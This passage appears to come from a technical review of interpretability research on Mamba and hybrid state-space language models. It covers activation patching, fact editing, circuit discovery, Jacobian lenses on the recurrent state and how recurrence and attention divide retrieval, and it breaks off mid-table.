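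## Do activation patching and circuit discovery work on Mamba?

Activation patching doesn't depend on attention, and in a Mamba block researchers can patch the input, the output, the result of the convolution, the recurrent state or the output gate. Choosing among these is difficult because Mamba-1 has no heads or MLPs, the usual units of a circuit. It has only whole blocks and the thousands of channels inside them.

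### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In one example, the clean prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completed with "basketball". The corrupted prompt replaced Jordan with Pelé, and the answer became "soccer". A third pass reran the corrupted prompt with an activation copied from the clean run. The score was the share of the drop in the original answer's probability that this patch reversed, averaged over 400 facts.

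In the residual stream, the effects were concentrated in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") and in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Earlier work on GPT models had found the same two sites. The late site is expected, since a patch there restores a nearly finished computation. The early site suggests that Mamba, like a transformer, retrieves facts about a person once it has processed the whole name.

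Mamba matches transformers less closely inside the block. The output of the state-space recurrence mattered only at the late site, as attention outputs do in transformers. But no part of a Mamba block mattered only at the early site, as MLP outputs do in transformers. The output gate had a slightly stronger effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effect was weak overall. Only the block's complete output had a strong effect at both sites.

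Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of the recurrence and the gate from the effect of the complete output, and a large remainder was left at the early site. They attribute it to W_o, the matrix that projects the block's output into the residual stream. But W_o is the same in both runs, so the remainder more likely arises because the recurrence and the gate are multiplied together. If both factors are 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, restoring either one raises the product from 1 to 2, but restoring both raises it to 4. The joint gain is 3 and the separate gains add up to 2, which leaves a remainder of 1 that comes from restoring both factors together.

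### Editing a fact

Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes a fact by altering one weight matrix. It treats the matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, and the new value v is an output that gradient descent has tuned to produce the desired answer. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

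so W′k = v, while any input perpendicular to k gives the same output as before. Gated DeltaNet performs much the same operation on its memory at every token, whereas ROME performs it once on the weights.

In a transformer, ROME edits an MLP matrix. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues separately tried editing the matrix that feeds the convolution and recurrence, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix, W_o. They used 2,000 false facts, such as making Emmanuel Macron the president of England, and checked whether each edit worked, whether it held when the prompt was reworded, and whether it left related facts alone. All three matrices gave high combined scores on these three tests over a range of early and middle layers, and W_o scored highest. Edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, and edits to both the gate matrix and W_o generalised worse after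 about layer 43 of 64.

The same edit can be made in three different matrices, so a successful edit is limited evidence of where the model stores a fact. It shows that a change at that point can override the answer, but not that the fact was stored there. In the patching experiments, the gate was the closest match to a transformer's MLP, yet it was not the best place to edit.

Cutting a single connection between two tokens is a standard experiment on attention, but it did not transfer to Mamba. Sharma and colleagues subtracted one token's direct contribution to a later token's recurrent output, and Mamba could often still use the earlier token. The convolution had already copied it into the next three positions, and the nonlinearity after the convolution makes it impossible to calculate exactly how much to remove. They instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average,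 which hides the token from all later positions. Hiding the subject hurt performance in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, consistent with the patching results. But it also changed every position between the subject and the final token, so it can't show what information reaches the final token directly.

### The indirect object circuit

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a circuit rather than factual recall. It uses the 370-million-parameter Mamba, the smallest that does the indirect object task well (about 96% accuracy), and prompts with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the text stops just before naming the person to whom Lauren and Isaac give a necklace. The correct continuation is "Lucas".

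Replacing the input to one layer with its value from a corrupted prompt hurt performance most at layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48 (numbered from 0). Deleting a layer's output identified the same two layers as most important. Another experiment blocked every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but only 18% included layer 0, which suggests that layer 0 usually processes information within each token position.

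At layer 39, each name entered the recurrent state one token late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's inputs separately for each relative position and found that the input that mattered came from the preceding token. Layer 39's convolution therefore shifts each name forward by one position before the recurrence stores it.

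To see how the layer represents names, they averaged 50 to 100 activations for each name at the recurrence's input. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. They conclude that the recurrence stores names linearly, although the edit changes what enters the state, not the state itself. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with averages from the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. An earlier layer must already have marked the repetition, because the convolution in this model reaches back only two tokens, too few to detect it. (The weight for the third token back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

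For the circuit as a whole, they adapted edge attribution patching. The usual version adds up its gradient-based estimates over all token positions. The positional version keeps them apart, so the score of the connection from layer i to layer j at position p is

a_(i→j)(p) = (o′_i(p) − o_i(p)) · g_j(p),

where o_i and o′_i are layer i's outputs on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and g_j is the gradient of the performance measure with respect to layer j's input. A connection that matters at a name but not at a comma then shows up as such. The method confirmed the importance of layer 39 and indicated that its useful output goes to the final token. In a circuit with 85.2% accuracy, removing layer 39's connections at all other positions cost only 1.4 percentage points.

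The tools ran on Mamba with modest changes and gave consistent results about layer 39. The resulting account is still much less detailed than the one for GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues identified roles for most of the important heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open how the earlier layers detect the repeated name, how the later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer, and why the convolution shifts the names.

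### Recall with and without attention

Simpler tasks suggest a reason for the shift. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on associative recall. The model reads key-value pairs, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then a query that repeats one of the keys, such as C, and should output that key's value, 3. They corrupted the original C, which made the right answer unlikely, then restored the clean activation at the second layer's input at one of three positions: the key, its value or the final query.

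Restoring activations at each of the three positions helps distinguish between mechanisms. If restoring them at the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, as in induction. If restoring them at the query's position brings it back, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the widest models.

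| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, works like the transformer, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the whole task in one layer. Patching revealed this difference in mechanism between Based and Mamba, whereas accuracy alone would have suggested only that one performs better than the other.

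But patching between layers couldn't show what Mamba's single layer does. When Arora and colleagues patched inside it, they found that the convolution usually carried the key's information forward to the next key in the list, and the recurrence then retrieved the answer. Mamba failed the task unless its convolution reached at least one token back. They count this as a form of induction in which the convolution plays the role of a transformer's previous-token head. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, the convolution instead brought each key to its own value's position.

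Arora and colleagues then built a harder task in which related symbols can be several tokens apart, so a short fixed shift can't reliably join them. Mamba mostly kept its one-layer method. With the convolution removed, it still learned the task, scoring 93.4% at the largest width, but its patching pattern now matched the transformer's two-layer induction. The mechanism therefore depends on the task and on small architectural details, as well as on whether the model has attention. All these models were small and trained on synthetic data, so the results show what Mamba can learn but don't establish which mechanisms large Mamba language models actually use.

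### Transcoders for Mamba blocks

Transcoders offer a finer unit of analysis than a whole layer. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model component's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead reproduces an activation. In transformers, researchers usually train transcoders on MLPs. The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* trains them on complete Mamba blocks, because a Mamba block has no separate MLP.

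If a feature in an earlier layer has strength z and writes the vector d to the residual stream, its contribution to a later feature that reads along the vector e is then z(e · d). To trace a feature back to earlier tokens, the method uses the recurrence's hidden attention weights, one channel at a time. It treats the convolution and the output gate as rescalings at a single position.

The worked example uses a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words like "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 activates strongly. Switching that feature on after "I'm so" alone also made the model predict "hungry", and switching it on during story writing made the model write about dinners and baking. The tracing method showed that the feature drew on the word "eat" through a single channel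 in layer 0.

The interventions support the feature's role, but the path back to "eat" depends on the attribution formula. The indirect object and recall studies reveal a weakness in that formula. It treats the convolution as a rescaling, so if the convolution moves a name or key to the next position, the formula will credit the wrong token. The transcoder also takes only the current position's vector as input, although a Mamba block's output depends on earlier tokens too, so it can predict their influence only to the extent that this vector already reflects it. The post describes this as a minor problem in practice but gives no figures for how accurately the transcoders reproduce the blocks. Its example is a useful demonstration on a tiny model, but there is no evidence yet that the method scales.

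### Two sets of heads for the state sink

All these studies find components that matter, but Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, asked whether components other than those a probe picks out would also have worked. They studied the state sink, a tendency in Mamba for the step size Δ to rise at boundary tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker and newlines. A larger step size overwrites more of the recurrent state. The state sink resembles the attention sink, the spare attention weight that transformer heads put on the first token, but Mamba has no softmax to cause it.

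In Mamba-2, the channels of a head share one step size, so the head is the natural unit of analysis. Jiang and Zhang's probe measures how much each head's step-size signal rises at each kind of boundary token. A head counts as a beginning-of-text specialist if only the beginning-of-text token pushes its signal past a threshold. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 254 heads qualify, about 5% of the total. Jiang and Zhang silenced these specialists and, for comparison, separately silenced the 254 most active heads, only 13 of which were also specialists.

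The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, beyond that caused by silencing random sets of the same size. An increase of one nat means the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability.

| Heads silenced | Text start, 1.3B | Newline, 1.3B | Text start, 2.7B | Newline, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
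| Only those in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists not in the other set | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads that are not specialists | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The most active heads have the larger effect in every column, so the effect is clearly not confined to the specialists. However, the lower rows weaken the case for two independent circuits. In the smaller model, the specialists outside the overlap have less effect than random heads, and the specialists' whole effect seems to come from the 11 shared heads. In the larger model, the most active heads depend on the shared heads in the same way at the start of a text. Each set keeps a clear effect without the shared heads only for newlines in the larger model.

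Where the intervention was made mattered even more than which heads were chosen. Replacing the input-dependent part of the specialists' step size, which is the signal the probe reads, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A rise of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15%, while a rise of 1.5 to 7.3 nats lowers it by a factor of roughly 4 to 1,500. The 7.3-nat rise was for newlines in Wikipedia text; the corresponding rise in a more varied collection was only 1.64 nats.

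The comparison is uneven because silencing a head's output removes everything the head does. The step-size intervention leaves a learned default in place, so the head still writes to its state. Even so, the comparison shows that these heads' importance does not come mainly from how their step size responds to the text, although the probe used step size to identify them.

The specialist heads also matter for retrieving facts from a text. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and tested whether the model could retrieve it. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none with the specialists silenced. It still succeeded in all 30 when other heads with similarly high step sizes were silenced, so in Mamba-2 the collapse is specific to the specialists. Mamba-1 also went from 30 to 0, but the same control reduced its retrieval to zero too, so this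 result is weak evidence about the specialists in particular.

### Do transformers have the same problem?

Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared step size is responsible. A Mamba-2 head has to respond to several kinds of boundary token with one gate, so overlapping groups of heads might share the work. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size, changing the step size at the start of a text produced most of the effect of silencing the output. That supports their view, although the Mamba-1 intervention was stronger because it also removed the learned default. In four Pythia transformers, very few heads specialised in two kinds of boundary token, and silencing those heads did almost nothing. But the decisive test used two rival sets of heads with the overlap removed, and Jiang and Zhang report it only for Mamba-2.

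Other work shows that a transformer can have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that can perform the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, or 4.1% of their union. With either set alone, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test example.

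Backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones fail, are a familiar kind of redundancy in this task. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different because both sets exist in the same undamaged model and each works without the other. But in one of their own checks, removing the first set cut accuracy to 46%, even though 93% of the second set and the rest of the network remained. The second set works alone but not alongside the rest of that network, so setting nearly every connection to zero may create a network that can solve the task in a way the intact model doesn't use.

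In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without forcing the circuits to differ. They ran ACDC, the automated method that removes connections one by one, on a copying task in five Pythia models. They obtained 75 circuits by varying how common the copied words were and repeating each search three times. Circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each worked about equally well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers known to use two separate mechanisms, which makes the negative result more credible.

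In both transformers and Mamba, a circuit that passes the usual tests may be one of many that would pass, and two different circuits may perform the same computation. In Mamba-2, a head's gate can be a good guide to whether the head matters but a poor guide to what it does. Jiang and Zhang propose a check that takes little compute. They suggest finding a second set of components with a different kind of probe, then silencing the components unique to each set. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs.

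An intervention can also be useful without identifying a precise unit. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a bottleneck at layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. Repeating the procedure on other state-space models raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But the selection in Mamba kept 668 of 768 candidates, so the gain is much stronger evidence for the choice of layer than for the choice of activations within it.

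*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* tests whether a component's effect stays the same when an earlier component is altered. In the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, altering an S-inhibition head changed a name mover's contribution by a median of only 2.62% of its usual value, so the single-head measurement was a reasonable guide there. The tests cover two transformers and one hybrid but no pure state-space model. In Mamba, the obvious pair to patch together is the recurrence and the output gate, because each block multiplies them together and patching them separately left part of the effect on factual recall unexplained.

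## Should one read the residual stream or the recurrent state?

A recurrent model holds its intermediate results in the residual stream and the recurrent state. Each token has its own residual stream, while each layer has a recurrent state that is carried from token to token and so holds a compressed record of the text up to that point. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, a single layer's state holds 32 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one position. Researchers started with the residual stream because most transformer tools read it.

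### Transformer tools on the residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three standard tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. The tuned lens needed no changes and predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. Mamba's earliest layers mostly decoded to the input token, because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them.

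Probes for suppressed knowledge also worked on Mamba. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The best probe's average area under the curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a transformer of similar size. The residual stream therefore often held the right answer while the model gave the wrong one, though this probe did no better than chance on two of the eleven tasks.

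Steering worked less well. Vectors built from contrasting answers changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on the transformer, and they barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either model.

Paulo and colleagues then applied the same method to the recurrent state. State steering changed behaviour in both recurrent models. Combining it with residual steering helped slightly more, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, probably because changing the residual stream already alters what later layers write into their states. One practical advantage of steering the state is that it carries a change forward to later tokens. To make RWKV write a story in French, they added a vector to the state only once, at the last token before the response, whereas residual steering usually adds one at every token.

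They left decoding predictions from the state to future work. This is difficult because the state has a different size from the residual stream and no obvious connection to the vocabulary. In the small models of *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, the raw state had no clear pattern, but projecting it into vocabulary space revealed the stored table of keys and values. Doing the same in a large language model requires a more general way to find that projection.

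### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a lens that derives its projection from the model's own derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and the output is the final-layer stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens averages this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

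J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)], with t′ ≥ t.

It then decodes an activation as

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l)).

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The tuned lens's map is trained to match the model's final output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that this lens tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. Their own lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

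Averaging also makes the lens miss directions whose effects cancel out across contexts. Suppose that nudging an activation in some direction raises the score of "Seattle" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another. The average effect is 2, so the lens detects the direction. If the effects are +3 and −3, the average is 0, and the lens misses the direction even though it matters in both contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens weights each direction by the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, its consistency across later positions and its consistency across contexts. The lens therefore favours lasting content, such as a document's topic, over content that changes with every word. They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged.

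The lens's formula does not require the model to use attention. Researchers have also applied the lens to looped transformers, which reuse their layers several times, and to the diffusion model DiffusionGemma.

### A lens for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba by differentiating with respect to the state instead of the residual stream. They built two versions because a change to the state can affect both the layer's output at the current token and, through its later states, its later outputs.

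The full-path lens includes both routes:

J_full = E[∂Z / ∂s_(l,t)],

where Z is the sum of the final-layer streams over the positions in the text. The readout-only lens keeps just the route through the current output y:

J_read = E[(∂Z / ∂y_(l,t)) C_(l,t)].

In a simple example, the state is a single number, C = 1, and two more tokens follow, each keeping 0.9 of the state. If every output goes straight into the final stream, raising the state by 1 changes the three outputs by 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The full-path derivative is their sum, 2.71, while the readout-only derivative counts only the first output and is 1. In a real network, the readout-only lens still includes effects on later tokens that pass through the layers above.

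Both versions turn a state into a vector in the same space as the final residual stream, so Wang and Reid could add the state reading to the residual reading, either directly or after scaling each to length one.

They fitted the lenses on 1,000 WikiText prompts of up to 128 tokens each, for Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and two versions of Mamba-3 (1.5 billion). Pythia-2.8b was the transformer control. The test prompts came from six families: multi-step facts, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept. For example, when asked to name the country north of the state with the Space Needle, a model might represent Seattle before it outputs "Canada".

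The score depends on the concept's best rank across all layers. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top hundred scores 0. The score measures whether the lens finds the concept, regardless of the model's answer. The table gives the results for Mamba-2, with the state read through the full-path lens.

| Task | Logit lens | Residual lens | State lens | Both, scaled | Residual plus scrambled state |
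|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

On Mamba-2, the state lens beats the residual Jacobian lens on all six families, and combining the two does better still on five. Part of this lead comes from the residual lens's poor performance on Mamba-2, where it loses to the plain logit lens on three families. On Pythia, it beats both the logit lens and the tuned lens on every family and scores 0.736 on order of operations. The state lens also beats the logit lens on all six families, but its margin on order of operations is 0.148, compared with 0.335 over the residual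 lens.

The residual lens may be weak because Mamba-2's derivatives vary a great deal with context. Wang and Reid computed exact Jacobians at 200 positions, one per prompt, and found that their average cosine similarity was only 0.033 at the first layer and rose to 0.537 at layer 56. An average of such dissimilar matrices may describe few of them well. These Jacobians cover only effects at the same position, so this explanation remains uncertain.

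The permuted-state control tests whether the state lens benefits simply from having more numbers to read. Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, which keeps the state's size but destroys its meaning. Scores for the state alone fell to between 0.021 and 0.164, so the real readings depend on which values are in which coordinates. However, adding the shuffled state to the residual reading still improved scores on four of the six families, perhaps because taking the best rank over 63 layers rewards any extra variation. The residual reading with the shuffled state is therefore a fairer baseline for the combined reading than the residual reading alone. Compared with that baseline, the combined reading scores much higher on arithmetic (0.807 versus 0.515) but only slightly higher on poetry.

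In the other models, the better of the two state lenses beat the residual lens on five families for Mamba-1, five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for the other. Directly adding the two readings beat the residual lens on at least five families in every Mamba model.

Nemotron-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, was a harder case. The combined reading beat the residual lens on four families, but it omitted the attention cache, the keys and values that attention layers store for earlier tokens. A full reading of a hybrid would have to cover the residual stream, the recurrent state and the attention cache, especially since, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent state can carry the target that an attention layer then retrieves.

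### What stays readable

The two readings also differ over time, and each can miss an answer that the other shows. On the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at layer 28 of Mamba-2 ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual lens, Seattle was in the top hundred at "Needle", dropped out in every layer while the model processed the words about the northern border, and returned at the last token. The opposite happened on a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top hundred, even though the model answered correctly.

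To go beyond selected prompts, Wang and Reid fed the models lists of 80 words. At each point they counted how many of the words already read were among the lens's top five tokens in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the count for the state lens averaged 7.5 in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. For the residual lens, it averaged 2.1 in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger transformer whose figure comes from their earlier *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

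A transformer keeps earlier words in an attention cache that the residual lens doesn't read, so these counts don't show that Mamba remembers more. The counts also depend heavily on how many layers the lens covers. Mamba-1's rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid used all 63 layers instead of a sparse subset. The models never had to recite the list, so the test measures what an observer can read from the state, not how much of it the model can use.

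### Reading a concept and redirecting an answer

Wang and Reid tested use by editing concepts. In the simpler task, a model that is about to name Canada as its example of a country should switch to Brazil. An edit succeeds if "Brazil" enters the model's five likeliest next tokens. The method from the original lens paper swaps the amounts of the Canada and Brazil directions in the activation, which backfires if the activation already contains more of the Brazil direction. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the old concept to the new one:

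x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a),

where x is the activation and a and b are the directions for the old and new concepts, each of length one.

The harder task is to edit an intermediate step. If the model is asked for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, it should answer "Isaac". The table shows how often sign-guarded steering succeeded at each task when applied to the state alone or to both the state and the residual stream.

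| Model | Names new concept, state only | Names new concept, both | Gives new answer, state only | Gives new answer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 489 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

Editing the state alone is often enough to make a model name a concept. Edits of the same size in random directions almost never worked, so the directions the lens found do affect the output. The swap method did much worse on the state, succeeding in one of 335 trials on Mamba-2, although sign-guarded edits can also be larger than swaps. When Wang and Reid held the edits to a small fixed size, the new concept reached Mamba-2's top five in only 49 of 335 trials but moved up the ranking in 332.

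Very few edits produced the right new answer. In the Einstein example, all four models said "Newton" when the edit covered both the residual stream and the recurrent state. Across the 90 questions, each model gave the inserted concept itself as the answer between 37 and 74 times. The steering seems to push a word towards the output more than it replaces a step in the reasoning. In Mamba-3, adding the residual edit even undid the state edit's successes.

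Mamba-2 has the clearest gap between what a lens can read from the state and what editing the state changes. Its state lens had the most consistent lead over the residual lens, yet steering the state gave the requested answer on only 2 of 90 questions, and the unedited model already gave one of those. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the concepts the lens found in the state, at every position and in each of the middle layers, Mamba-2 kept all 37 of its initially correct answers. The same operation on the residual stream left only 22. So far there is little evidence that Mamba-2 answers such questions by relying on what the state lens reads.

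The failure isn't specific to recurrent models, since sign-guarded steering redirected only 2 of 90 answers in Pythia, a transformer. Both models are also weak at the task. Before any edit, Mamba-2 answered 25 of the 90 original questions correctly and Pythia answered 19. A different editing rule redirected 47 answers in Qwen3.6-27B, so larger recurrent models might do better as well.

### Replacing a single write

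A lens reads the recurrent state after many tokens have written to it. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead examines what a single token adds. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, that addition is the matrix k_t v_tᵀ, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot replace because its features are vectors. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose features are matrices of the same form, then replaced a token's write with the strongest feature and let the model continue.

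In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid, this disturbed the final output less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The rate was 88.1% on a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2. Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, and in the layer studied most closely the median disturbance was still 0.40 nats, compared with 1.09 for deletion. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the features did no better than deletion, disturbing the output less 48% of the time, even though that autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately.

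Young could also steer Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its recurrent state. Strong writes to the state at three consecutive positions made the model more likely to use a chosen word in its next 20 tokens. For words that initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, the success rate rose from a third to 100%. Across all types of target word, it rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

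### Scaling activations at a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues scaled up activations at layer 20 of a small Mamba without decoding the state. To choose that layer, they used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts and estimates how much each part contributes. The entropy of these contributions peaked at layer 20, where it was 1.19, compared with 1.02 in the layer before and 0.92 in the layer after. They interpret the peak as a bottleneck that forces varied information through a few parameters. That interpretation is debatable, since higher entropy normally means contributions are spread more widely. Ablation gives stronger evidence that the layer is unusual, because ablating layer 20 changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for each of its neighbours.

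Within the layer, they summed the recurrent hidden states over the text, weighted by hidden attention, and kept the components that varied most between inputs. They then set each component to zero in turn. This lowered accuracy by at least 2% for 435 components, which they multiplied by 5, and had little effect either way for another 155, which they multiplied by 2. The intervention is therefore broad, amplifying 77% of all the layer's components.

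The average gain of 8.27% suggests that the recipe is useful beyond the model on which Mohan and colleagues developed it. The controls provide less evidence about why it works. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the small Mamba scored 72.5% both before and after the scaling. Scaling random components gave 67.0%, and applying the procedure to the neighbouring layers gave 69.0% and 59.0%. In that test, careful selection prevented a drop in the score but did not raise it, although they report their largest gain on the same benchmark elsewhere.

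In a finer analysis, Mohan and colleagues trace much of the bottleneck to the learned default of the step size, which helps set how quickly the state loses information. But multiplying an activation by 5 can't recover information the state has already lost, so the gains fit better with a signal that was present but too weak for later layers to use. They also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts, but they did not test its seven changes separately.

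## How do recurrence and attention divide the work in a hybrid model?

A hybrid stores earlier text in both its attention cache and its recurrent states. The lens readings of Nemotron left out the cache, and it is hard to say what they missed without knowing what the model uses each store for. Researchers have mostly studied this through retrieval, the ability to find a specific item in the prompt and repeat it. In 2025, the evidence suggested that attention alone handled retrieval, but experiments from 2026 show that the recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers look for.

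### The case for attention alone

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that when a model must answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a few heads do the retrieval in two steps. A gather head collects the content of each option at the option's last token, a line break. An aggregate head at the end of the prompt then attends to the line break of the right option and copies what it finds. A pruned Llama 3.1 scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With either head switched off, it scored about 25%, which is chance for four options.

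Two pure state-space models used the same two steps, but their hidden attention was blurrier and they needed more heads. The pruned Llama reached 98% of the full model's score with one aggregate head, whereas a Mamba-1 model needed four channels to reach 86%. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found that small Mamba models performed recall in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to their own use of pretrained models and natural benchmarks.

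In a hybrid, attention seems to take over the second step. Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, which combines many Mamba-2 layers with two shared attention layers. They stopped nine attention heads from reading anything at the final position and left the Mamba layers unchanged. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests that don't require answering with a letter stayed at about 70%. They also built a Mamba-2 copy of Llama one layer at a time. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, and restoring one original attention layer raised that to 50%.

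Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid one sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays and asked two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find it. They kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention weights in each attention layer. Jamba needed only 5 of its 32 heads per attention layer for near-perfect retrieval. With no attention heads, all three models scored zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models.

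Without attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tests. With five attention heads per layer, it lost only six points on MMLU. Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval depends entirely on attention, not on the recurrent layers.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments give good evidence that these models can't retrieve without attention. They don't show that attention can retrieve alone, because none of them intervened on the recurrent layers.

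Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed the recurrent and attention components in turn from two hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, while Falcon-H1-0.5B runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer. Perplexity, in the table below, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

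| Model and measure | Intact | Recurrence removed | Attention removed |
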